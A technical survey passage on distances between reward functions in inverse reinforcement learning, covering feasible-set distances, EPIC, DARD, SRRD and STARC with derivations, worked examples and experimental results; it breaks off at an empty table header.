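### Distances in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, so researchers need to measure how close the inferred reward is to the true one. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, observe that the field has no commonly agreed measure. One difficulty is that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour. Much of the theory aims to recover the feasible set, meaning all rewards under which the expert is optimal, rather than a single reward.

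The Hausdorff distance between two feasible sets is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) use it in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with the sup-norm as the distance between rewards. They prove that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities cause only small changes in the feasible set, provided that the expert's actions are known and that the reward may depend on the state, action and time step.

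The result fails if the reward may depend only on the state. Suppose the expert's action makes one state slightly more likely than another action would. A tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can make that state appear slightly less likely under the expert's action, so the same choice implies the opposite preference between states. With rewards between −1 and 1, the sets of feasible rewards under the true and estimated probabilities are at least 1 apart, however small the error. Rewards inferred from behaviour can therefore change abruptly, just as optimal behaviour can when rewards change slightly.

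Other work connects distances between rewards to regret. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) uses weighted averages of the differences between rewards. If every state, action and time step has a positive weight, a small average limits the true value lost by an agent that optimises the recovered reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves a bound in the opposite direction for rewards that are nonnegative and sum to 1. If the expert falls short of the optimum by at most ε under every reward in the estimated set, then each of those rewards lies within a constant times ε of a reward that makes the expert optimal. The constant depends only on the environment.

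Zhao and colleagues compare a policy's values under two rewards, averaged over the states the policy visits. Their strictest measure takes the largest such difference over all policies, much like the column of returns in the table of candidates. If the estimated reward never exceeds the true one, it needs to be accurate only for one nearly optimal policy to limit regret, because it cannot make any other policy look better than it is. In the running example, an estimate of 0.9, 0.5 and −5 for A, B and C is wrong by 5 on C, so the bound 2ε/(1−γ) is 100. But the estimate never overstates a reward and understates A's return by only 1, so regret is at most 1.

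Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer who infers rewards from someone still learning what to do. They compare three measures of the observer's error, from weakest to strongest:

- the best-response distance, which is the total true reward lost by acting on the observer's predictions;
- the KL divergence between the random policies that the predicted and true rewards would produce;
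- the norm of the difference between the rewards.

If a learner's average regret tends to zero, the observer can always achieve a small best-response distance by predicting a reward of 1 for the learner's previous action and 0 for all others. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, acting on these predictions repeats the learner's choices one round late, so the total loss is at most the learner's regret plus 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a small error under the two stronger measures. Always taking route A, for example, is consistent with valuing the routes at 1, 0.8 and 0; at 1, 0 and 0.8; or all equally.

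The observer can learn more from a learner whose mistakes are informative. Suppose the learner picks each route with probability proportional to exp(β × return), with β = 0.5. If routes A, B and C have returns of 10, 8 and 0, the learner takes A about 2.7 times as often as B and 148 times as often as C. The observer can work out the differences in return from the logarithms of these ratios. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the norm error for learners whose behaviour converges to this pattern, but the bound is weaker when some actions are rare. It is an open question whether an observer of such a learner can also guarantee a small KL divergence.

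They warn that a small best-response distance identifies only the best action, and that the inferred reward may lead to the wrong behaviour in a different environment. For example, predicting rewards of 1, 0 and 0 for routes A, B and C gives a best-response distance of zero as long as A is available. If A closes, an agent that optimises this prediction has no reason to prefer B to C.

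## Comparing rewards after removing shaping: EPIC, DARD and SRRD

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to compare two reward functions without training an agent or knowing the transition probabilities. EPIC first replaces each reward function with a canonical version, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping. It then measures how strongly the two canonical versions correlate. Two later distances, DARD and SRRD, keep this design but change how the canonical version is computed, because EPIC depends on rewards for transitions that may be impossible or missing from the data.

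### Removing the shaping

Draw two states X and X′ independently from some distribution over states, and an action U from some distribution over actions. EPIC's canonical reward R° is

R°(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,X′) − R(s,U,X′) − γR(X,U,X′)]

Write m(s) for E[R(s,U,X′)], the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are both random, and m̄ for the average of m over states. The formula becomes

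R°(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

The two middle terms together form a shaping term with potential m, and the last term is a constant, so R° ranks policies exactly as R does.

Now suppose a designer shapes R with a potential Φ, whose average over states is Φ̄. This changes m(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s), and the four terms of the formula change as follows:

- R(s,a,s′) changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s);
- γm(s′) changes by γ²Φ̄ − γΦ(s′);
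- −m(s) changes by Φ(s) − γΦ̄;
- −γm̄ changes by γΦ̄ − γ²Φ̄.

These changes sum to zero, so every shaped version of R has the same canonical reward.

The formula needs a reward for every pair of states, including jumps between routes that never happen in the running example. Suppose the reward depends only on the state the agent enters, and is 1 for A, 0.8 for B, and 0 for C and the start. If X and X′ are uniform over the four states, m(s) is 0.45 for every state. The table shows the canonical reward for moving from the start to B, first for the true reward and then for the version shaped with Φ = 100 on B.

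| Term | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| R(s,a,s′) | 0.8 | 90.8 |
| γm(s′) | 0.405 | −69.345 |
| −m(s) | −0.45 | −22.95 |
| −γm̄ | −0.405 | 1.845 |
| Canonical reward | 0.35 | 0.35 |

### Measuring the correlation

EPIC compares the two canonical rewards on transitions from a coverage distribution, which the user chooses. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the canonical rewards on these transitions, the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance

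D_EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The correlation ρ is the average product of the two variables after each is shifted to mean 0 and scaled to standard deviation 1. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number therefore doesn't change ρ. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

If Z₁ and Z₂ are the two variables after this standardisation, the average of (Z₁ − Z₂)² is 2 − 2ρ. The Pearson distance is half the root-mean-square difference between them, so it satisfies the triangle inequality, which makes EPIC a pseudometric. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the true reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate, researchers can build a stand-in that is easier to evaluate and within ε of it. Every learned reward is then at most ε further from the true reward than from the stand-in.

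The table gives EPIC distances in the running example, computed with uniform coverage of all 16 pairs of states, and the normalised regret of an agent that is optimal for the second reward.

| First and second reward | EPIC distance | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| R and 100R | 0 | 0 |
| R and R shaped with Φ = 100 on B | 0 | 0 |
| R and 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.08 | 0 to 0.2 |
| R and 1, 0, 0.8 | 0.62 | 0 |
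| R and 0, 0.8, 1 | 0.78 | 1 |
| R and −R | 1 | 1 |

Optimizing the reward 1, 0, 0.8 causes no regret while route A is open, but its EPIC distance from R is large because it reverses the order of B and C.

### The regret bound

For a policy that is optimal for R̂, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ D_EPIC(R, R̂) / (1−γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square reward over the coverage distribution, and K measures how well that distribution covers the two optimal policies. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most K times that transition's probability under the coverage distribution.

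The proof has four steps:

1. The two-bracket argument for regret works with an average error in place of the largest one. At each step, a policy's expected reward error is at most K times the average absolute error over the coverage distribution, written ‖R − R̂‖₁. Regret is therefore at most 2K‖R − R̂‖₁/(1−γ).
2. The average absolute value of a function never exceeds its root-mean-square value, because the variance of the absolute value cannot be negative. So ‖R − R̂‖₂ can replace ‖R − R̂‖₁.
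3. Dividing each canonical reward by its own root-mean-square size gives a standardised reward with the same optimal policies. The root-mean-square difference between the two standardised rewards is 2D_EPIC, so regret under the standardised true reward is at most 4K·D_EPIC/(1−γ).
4. Returning to the original scale multiplies this by ‖R°‖₂. The canonical reward has four terms, each no larger than ‖R‖₂ in root-mean-square size, so ‖R°‖₂ ≤ 4‖R‖₂.

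With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of possible (s,a,s′) triples. The bound is loose even in small problems. In the running example, for the proxy 0.9, 0.9, 0, K is 16 and ‖R‖₂ is 0.64, so the bound is about 128, although no agent can lose more than 10. The bound is still useful because it shows that regret goes to zero as the EPIC distance does, whatever the transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues extend this result to continuous states and actions for rewards that vary smoothly.

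They also explain why no such distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If every action leads to the same random choice of next state, all policies can earn the same return, and regret is then zero no matter how different the rewards are.

### Two simpler distances: NPEC and ERC

Since nobody had compared reward functions directly before, Gleave and colleagues built two other distances to test EPIC against. One of them, NPEC (Nearest Point in Equivalence Class), searches all shaped and rescaled versions of one reward for the version closest to the other. It divides that smallest distance by the corresponding distance for a reward of zero. Searching over versions of both rewards would not work, because both could shrink towards zero. NPEC is not always symmetric, and outside small problems the search uses gradient descent, which may not find the closest version.

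ERC (Episode Return Correlation) is the Pearson distance between the returns that the two rewards assign to the same episodes. It needs no canonicalisation if all episodes start in the same state, because shaping then shifts every return equally. With several starting states, shaping can give ERC almost any value. If both rewards get the same huge potential on one starting state, that potential dominates both sets of returns and the distance falls towards 0, whereas potentials of opposite sign push the distance towards 1.

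Both problems appeared in PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates along a line to reach the origin. A sparse reward and its shaped version are equivalent, but NPEC gave a distance of 0.58 between them and ERC gave 0.56, while EPIC gave less than 0.001. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while NPEC took over eight hours. Training agents on the rewards instead would have taken about four hours.

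### Does EPIC predict how well agents do?

Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by four methods: regression on true reward values, comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and an imitating policy together. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The coverage distribution came from random actions, an expert, or a policy that switched between the two.

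| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixed | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
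| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even in a maze not used to compute the distances. It is less reliable for finer differences. It places the comparison-based reward further from the true reward than the regression-based one, yet agents trained on the comparison-based reward did better in the new maze. Four learned rewards are too few to establish how closely distance and return are related.

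The adversarial rewards show that a distance can be more informative than the performance of the policy trained alongside a reward. The policies trained alongside these rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, close to the expert, but new agents trained on the rewards from scratch did badly. EPIC detected the problem without training new agents.

EPIC depended less on coverage than the alternatives. NPEC placed the state-only adversarial reward 96 times as far from the true reward as the comparison-based reward under random coverage, but only twice as far under expert coverage. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to make EPIC fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert behaviour rarely reach that spot, so EPIC puts Mirage very close to the true reward, but an agent trained on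 Mirage goes straight there. EPIC's distance revealed the difference only under the mixed coverage. Results were worse still when coverage was confined to a tiny region without the goal, where the regression-based reward and the state-only adversarial reward both scored about 0.71.

### Objections to EPIC

EPIC's regret bound grows with ‖R‖₂, the size of the reward. Skalse and colleagues argue that it should instead grow with the range of achievable returns, because a loss of 10 is trivial if returns range over thousands but is the largest possible loss if they range over 10. They show that no constant multiple of the EPIC distance bounds regret normalised by this range, so EPIC is not sound by their definition.

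This can happen in the running example. Suppose R and the proxy 0, 0.8, 1, which swaps A and C, both give an extra 100 for jumping from route C to route A. The agent can never make this jump, so an agent that optimises the proxy still takes C and has a normalised regret of 1. But the shared 100 dominates both canonical rewards, so the EPIC distance drops from 0.78 to 0.016. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds only because ‖R‖₂ rises from 0.64 to about 25.

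The EPIC distance can also be too large. EPIC removes potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, which includes any change to the rewards of impossible transitions. Adding 10 to R alone for the impossible jump from C to A changes no policy's return, but the new reward is 0.60 away from R, almost as far as the proxy that reverses B and C. A large EPIC distance therefore doesn't prove that two rewards rank any policies differently in the given environment.

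Both examples use a transition that cannot happen. Gleave and colleagues include such transitions deliberately, because an agent may later work in an environment where the jump from C to A is possible, and there the extra 10 would change its behaviour. In a similar example on a small grid, one reward favours a path and another penalises falling off a cliff beside it. The two rewards have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but not if the agent sometimes slips, and their EPIC distance is 0.27. A distance tied to one set of transition probabilities would miss this difference. Skalse and colleagues reply that one can use the transition function of the environment where the agent will work. This is a good answer when someone can at least sample from that environment.

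The bound also has a more technical problem, because Step 3 of the proof assumes that the coverage distribution draws states and actions independently, as the canonicalisation does. Gleave and colleagues allow other coverage distributions and use them in their PointMaze experiments, but Skalse and colleagues note that this breaks some of the theoretical results. For example, suppose coverage is uniform over the six possible transitions in the running example, and both R and the swapped proxy are given an extra 1,000 for the jump from C to A. The EPIC distance is then 0.004. With ‖R‖₂ also averaged over those six transitions, the formula gives a regret bound of about 3, but the agent loses 10.

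### DARD: using the transition function

Impossible transitions cause a further difficulty for learned rewards. A reward model for a home robot has never seen the robot teleport across a room, so its output for that transition is arbitrary. EPIC nevertheless averages over such outputs. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which draws next states from a model of the environment instead. Its canonical reward is

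R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,X₁) − R(s,U,X₂) − γR(X₂,U,X₁)]

where X₁ is a state that can follow s′, and X₂ is a state that can follow s. Shaping cancels much as in EPIC. The second and third terms remove Φ(s′) and Φ(s) but introduce the potentials of X₁ and X₂, which the last term then removes. The final step is again the Pearson distance.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal among moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. One test reward was correct on possible transitions and returned random noise on impossible ones. The others were learned by regression on a shaped version of the true reward or from preference comparisons. The table lists each reward's distance from the true reward, computed with coverage from random actions, and the return under the true reward of agents trained on it.

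| Reward | DARD, Balls | EPIC, Balls | Return, Balls | DARD, Reacher | EPIC, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC places the preference-based reward closer to the true reward than the regression-based one, although agents trained on it earned less than half as much. DARD orders the two correctly in both tasks, but the gap between its distances is a poor guide to the gap in returns, since distances of 0.050 and 0.064 correspond to returns of 82 and 33. Wulfe and colleagues also trained a regression model on shuffled transitions like those EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance fell to 0.014 in Bouncing Balls, which supports their view that unfamiliar transitions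 had caused the large distances.

DARD is less reliable when nearby transitions all have almost the same reward. It compares each reward with those of nearby transitions, so noise in the reward model then dominates the distance. This happened in PointMaze, where the agent barely moves in one step. Under random coverage, a regression-based reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. Making each time step five times as long reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

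Errors in the transition model don't matter if two rewards differ only by shaping and scale, because the shaping cancels under any model. Otherwise, they can hide a difference between the rewards. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts collisions, which may make two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions look equivalent unless the coverage data contain collisions. In their experiments, learned transition models mostly gave nearly the same distances as the accurate ones.

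DARD can still use impossible transitions. The last term of its formula pairs X₁, which follows s′, with X₂, and the two may have no direct connection. On a cycle of three states where the agent can only stay or move on, canonicalising the step from state 1 to state 2 requires a reward for jumping from 1 to 3. In the running example, canonicalising the first step onto route A requires a reward for the jump from C to A. With coverage of the six possible transitions and all three initial choices equally likely, adding 10 to the reward for that jump raises the DARD distance from 0 to 0.82, although no return changes. Wulfe and colleagues consider such transitions much closer to realistic ones than those EPIC uses, and found learned rewards fairly insensitive to them. They prove no regret bound for DARD.

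### SRRD: comparing rewards from incomplete data

Often a reward function is known only from a list of transitions and their rewards. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make at most 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that missing transitions distort both EPIC and DARD.

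EPIC's sample formula estimates m(s) by adding up the rewards for moving from s to each sampled state and dividing by the number of samples. If most of those transitions are missing from the data, the sum has few terms but the divisor stays the same, which distorts the average. In the running example, real data contain only one of the four transitions out of route B's state, the one that continues along B. For the reward shaped with Φ = 100, the estimate of m(B) is then −9.2/4 = −2.3 instead of −77.05, so most of the shaping stays in the canonical reward.

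Nyanhongo and colleagues measured the effect with eight states and random potentials of magnitude up to 20. The canonical reward for one transition should have been the same in all 1,000 simulations, but its standard deviation rose from 0 with complete data to 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77 per cent missing. DARD was more stable because it needs fewer transitions, but it uses only those near s and s′.

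Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), begins like DARD but replaces the last term with an average over the whole sample:

R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,U,X₁) − R(s,U,X₂) − γR(X₃,U,X₄)]

X₃ is any state from which a sampled transition starts, and X₄ is a state that follows it. This change leaves some shaping behind, namely the average of

γ²Φ(X₁) − γ²Φ(X₄) + γΦ(X₃) − γΦ(X₂)

SRRD removes it with four more terms:

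E[γ²R(X₁,U,X₅) − γR(X₂,U,X₆) + γR(X₃,U,X₆) − γ²R(X₄,U,X₅)]

where X₅ follows X₁ and X₆ follows X₂. Each new term cancels one leftover potential. The potentials of X₅ and X₆ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel too.

All but the last two terms use transitions that follow the environment's dynamics, so the data are likely to contain them. The last two terms can pair unconnected states, as in DARD, but the transitions they need include those from X₂ to X₆ and from X₁ to X₅, so the data should contain some of them.

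Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that shaping does not affect SRRD when the full reward function is available, and that regret goes to zero as the SRRD distance does. For incomplete data, they bound the ratio of the shaping left in the canonical reward to the largest size that reward could have. Let M be the largest absolute value of the potential and Z that of the unshaped reward. If the data include nearly all the transitions possible under the dynamics, this ratio is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC.

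This result is weaker evidence for SRRD than it looks. The largest possible size of the canonical reward is Z times the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for DARD. Multiplying each bound by this size gives the same limit on leftover shaping, 8M/3. A smaller upper bound also does not prove that the error itself is smaller.

The experiments are better evidence for SRRD. In a 20 by 20 Gridworld, Nyanhongo and colleagues sampled one set of transitions from a reward function and another from a shaped version of it, using between 1 and 2,000 runs of a random policy. The two rewards are equivalent, so the correct distance is zero. SRRD approached zero with less data than DARD, which generally needed less than EPIC. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, the data always covered less than 10 per cent of conceivable transitions, and EPIC did hardly better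 than a correlation with no canonicalisation. Because the test used only equivalent pairs, it could not show whether SRRD also gives distances near zero to rewards that are not equivalent.

A second experiment addressed that question by identifying agents from their rewards. The researchers created agents with distinct behaviour, computed reward functions from sets of each agent's trajectories, and hid the labels of 30 per cent of these functions. A nearest-neighbour classifier assigned each unlabelled reward to the agent whose rewards were closest. The experiment used seven domains, including the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records, and four ways of obtaining rewards. The table gives the percentage of rewards assigned to the correct agent in two of the domains.

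| Domain and source of rewards | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, specified by hand | 69.8 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| Gridworld, maximum-entropy inference | 57.4 | 57.5 | 68.9 | 70.0 |
| StarCraft II, game score | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| StarCraft II, maximum-entropy inference | 72.3 | 74.1 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| StarCraft II, adversarial inference | 75.1 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 77.0 |

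SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward source, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. Its lead was largest for rewards that were not inferred, some of which the researchers had shaped at random. Inferred rewards may differ in ways other than potential shaping, and none of the three distances removes those differences. SRRD and DARD take longer to compute than EPIC because they average over pairs of samples, rather than single samples, for each transition they compare. The classification results show that SRRD can distinguish between agents using incomplete data, but the experiment did not measure how much true return an agent would lose by optimising one reward in place of another.

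## STARC: distances that bound regret from above and below

EPIC, DARD and SRRD ignore differences due to potential shaping but not those due to S′-redistribution, so they can place two rewards far apart even if both rank all policies the same way. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances by Skalse and colleagues, ignores both. If the STARC distance between two rewards is small, an agent loses little by optimising one instead of the other. If it is large, some change of policy that doesn't reduce value under one reward reduces it a lot under the other. What counts as small or large depends on the environment.

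### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. Besides the sup-norm, common choices are the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. Computing a STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward R with a linear function c. This function changes R only by shaping and S′-redistribution, and it gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in these ways.
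2. Normalise each result by dividing c(R) by its norm. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are, using a norm or any metric that agrees with a norm up to constant factors, such as the angle.

Canonicalising removes differences due to shaping and S′-redistribution, and normalising removes differences due to scaling. The policy-ordering theorem then implies that the distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank policies the same way.

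The easiest canonicalisation to compute is value-adjusted levelling (VAL), which uses the values V^π of a fixed policy π:

c(R)(s,a,s′) = Σ_s″ P(s″|s,a) [R(s,a,s″) − V^π(s) + γV^π(s″)]

V^π depends on R, but π must be the same for every reward. Averaging over next states removes S′-redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ lowers V^π by Φ, so the two value terms change by Φ(s) − γΦ(s″), which cancels the shaping. The result is Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), the advantage of action a, which is the gain from taking a once and then following π instead of following π from the start.

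In the running example, let π pick each route with equal probability. The true returns of 10, 8 and 0 average 6, so the canonical rewards for choosing A, B and C are (4, 2, −6). Continuing along a route has a canonical reward of 0, because no other action is available there. The proxy 0.9, 0.9, 0 has returns of 9, 9 and 0, so its canonical rewards for the three choices are (3, 3, −6). Dividing each vector by its L2 norm, about 7.48 for the first and 7.35 for the second, gives (0.53, 0.27, −0.80) and (0.41, 0.41, −0.82). The angle between these is about 10.9 degrees, and their L2 distance is about 0.19. An agent that optimises the proxy and takes route B has a normalised regret of 0.2, but the distance and the regret need not be this close in general.

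The minimal canonicalisation instead picks the reward with the smallest norm among all those that differ from the original only by shaping and S′-redistribution. For the L2 norm there is exactly one such reward. For the true reward in the example, it gives about 0.05, 0.02 and −0.07 for the initial choices, and nine times as much for each later step. The returns are again 4, 2 and −6, but the rewards are spread over the whole route. The angle to the proxy is still 10.9 degrees in this example, but the two canonicalisations can give different angles in other environments. Skalse and colleagues find the minimal version convenient for proofs but hard to compute, whereas VAL needs only an estimate of V^π.

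Skalse's standard choice is the minimal version with half the L2 distance, which runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite ranking. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) says that almost all pairs of rewards are close to perpendicular and so are about 0.5 apart on this scale. The correct figure is about 0.71, because perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart and the distance is half of that. The distances below are not halved, so they run from 0 to 2.

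Rewards for impossible transitions do not affect STARC distances. If we add 10 to R for the impossible jump from route C to route A, which made the EPIC and DARD distances misleading, the STARC distance between R and the changed reward is 0. The STARC distance between R and the proxy that swaps A and C is 1.89, and it stays 1.89 if we add 100 to both rewards for that jump.

### Soundness and completeness

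Suppose that designers judge policies by R₁ while the agent optimises R₂. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U > 0 such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · d(R₁,R₂) · (max_π J₁(π) − min_π J₁(π))

It is complete if there is a constant L > 0 such that, for all R₁ and R₂, at least one pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

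J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · d(R₁,R₂) · (max_π J₁(π) − min_π J₁(π))

Completeness also requires d to be 0 between two rewards that each give all policies the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete.

Both definitions cover every move from π₁ to π₂ that does not lower the return under R₂. The policies need not be optimal, so a single training update of a poor policy counts if it meets this condition. The worst-case regret is the largest normalised loss over all such moves. The table compares it with the regret of an agent that is optimal for the second reward. The first reward is always the true reward R.

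| Second reward | Angle | STARC distance | Regret of optimal agent | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 on A, B, C | 10.9° | 0.19 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0.2, 0 | 38.2° | 0.65 | 0 | 0.6 |
| R plus 90 for entering B | 65.6° | 1.08 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 1, 0, 0.8 | 98.2° | 1.51 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0, 0.8, 1 | 141.8° | 1.89 | 1 | 1 |
| −R | 180° | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The proxy 1, 0, 0.8 does no harm to an agent that takes route A, but it can harm an agent that takes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. That agent's proxy return is 8, the same as for route C, so it can switch to C without lowering its proxy return. Its true return then falls from 9.6 to 0. The STARC distance tracks worst-case regret, so it is large for this proxy.

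The worst-case regret between R and the proxy 0.9, 0.9, 0 is 0.2 in both directions, unlike the regret of optimal agents. In general, worst-case regret can differ between directions, but only by a constant factor, because a STARC distance is symmetric and bounds the regret in each direction from above and below.

### The angle between projected rewards

The loss from moving from one policy to another is R₁ · (η₁ − η₂), where η₁ and η₂ are the occupancy measures of the first and second policy. The difference η₁ − η₂ is parallel to the polytope of occupancy measures, so only the part of R₁ parallel to the polytope can affect the loss. Shaping and S′-redistribution change only the perpendicular part. Projecting a reward onto the directions parallel to the polytope is therefore a canonicalisation, and for the L2 norm it is the minimal one.

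Let θ be the angle between the projections of R₁ and R₂, and suppose it is at most 90 degrees. Let r be the length of R₁'s projection, D the largest distance between two points of the polytope, and w the diameter of the largest ball that fits inside the polytope.

Among all moves that do not lower J₂, the costliest direction is the one that keeps J₂ constant and reduces J₁ as fast as possible. Moving a distance x in this direction costs x · r · sin θ. No move is longer than D, so the loss is at most D · r · sin θ. The ball leaves room for a move of length w in any direction, so a loss of w · r · sin θ is possible. The gap between the best and worst values of J₁ is at least w · r and at most D · r. Dividing by this gap gives

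(w/D) sin θ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ (D/w) sin θ

The L2 distance between the normalised projections is 2 sin(θ/2), which lies between sin θ and √2 sin θ for these angles, so the distance bounds the worst-case regret from both sides. If θ is more than 90 degrees, a move directly against R₁ raises J₂, so the worst-case regret is at least w/D.

In the running example, the polytope is an equilateral triangle and D/w is √3, or about 1.73. At an angle of 10.9 degrees, the worst-case regret must therefore lie between 0.11 and 0.33; it is actually 0.2. Other canonicalisations are not perpendicular projections, so they can distort angles. Skalse and colleagues complete the proof by showing that an invertible linear map shrinks any angle by at most a constant factor.

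### Uniqueness and its constants

Any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. If d₁ is complete with constant L₁ and d₂ is sound with constant U₂, then

L₁ · d₁ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂ · d₂

so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the roles of d₁ and d₂ gives the opposite bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that their answer to the question of how to measure reward differences is essentially complete, and that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially.

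In practice, the theorem guarantees less than this conclusion suggests, because its constants depend on the environment and can be enormous. Suppose an agent chooses once between going left and going right, and receives no reward after that. It starts in a common state in 999 out of 1,000 episodes and in a rare state otherwise. The table gives the rewards for going left, and the rewards for going right are their negatives.

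| First reward (common, rare) | Second reward (common, rare) | STARC distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 1.41 | 0.002 |
| 1, 1,000 | −1, 1,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

The L2 norm weights both states equally, although the agent hardly ever visits the rare one. The first pair of rewards disagrees only about the rare state, so the rewards are far apart but optimising one instead of the other causes almost no regret. In the second pair, a huge shared reward in the rare state makes the distance small even though the rewards disagree about the common state, and an agent that is optimal for the second reward has a normalised regret of 0.5. Here, U must be at least 500 and L at most 0.0014. The polytope is a rectangle about a thousand times as long as it is wide, so D/w is about 1,000.

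One member of the family has constants that hold in every environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that the gap between a reward's best and worst returns is a norm on canonical rewards, so it can serve both for normalising and for measuring. The distance d is then the largest value of J₁(π) − J₂(π) minus the smallest, after scaling both rewards so that their returns span exactly 1. For this distance,

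d/2 ≤ worst-case regret ≤ d

The upper bound follows from the earlier argument for errors that cancel, which works for any two policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁).

For the lower bound, write gap(f) for the largest value of a function f over policies minus the smallest. Linear programming duality implies that the worst-case regret equals gap(J₁ − λJ₂) for some λ ≥ 0. The gaps of J₁ and λJ₂ are 1 and λ, so |1 − λ| cannot exceed gap(J₁ − λJ₂). Therefore

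d = gap(J₁ − J₂) ≤ gap(J₁ − λJ₂) + |1 − λ| ≤ 2 × worst-case regret

This distance equals the worst-case regret in all three examples. It is 0.2 for the proxy (0.9, 0.9, 0), and 0.002 and 1.00 for the two pairs in the table above. However, computing it requires solving six planning problems, to find the best and worst policies for each reward and for the difference between the scaled rewards. Direct comparison of rewards was meant to avoid planning.

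### Tests in random environments

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures, including regret itself, by how well they correlate with regret in randomly generated environments. Each environment had 32 states and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95 and transitions that favoured a few next states. They also generated the rewards randomly and rescaled, shifted, shaped or sparsified some of them, applying each change with a fixed probability.

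A canonical reward in such an environment has 32 × 3 = 96 free numbers, and random directions in that many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. To also compare similar rewards, Skalse and colleagues moved from one random reward to another in 16 equal steps and compared the reward at each step with the starting one. Using 16 random pairs in each of 192 environments gave 49,152 comparisons. These are far from independent, since they come from only 3,072 random pairs.

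Each column of the table uses the same norm to normalise the rewards and to measure the distance between them. The weighted norm multiplies each entry by the probability of its transition. The shaping-only version of VAL leaves out the average over next states, so it is not a STARC canonicalisation.

| Canonicalisation | L2 | L1 | Weighted L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
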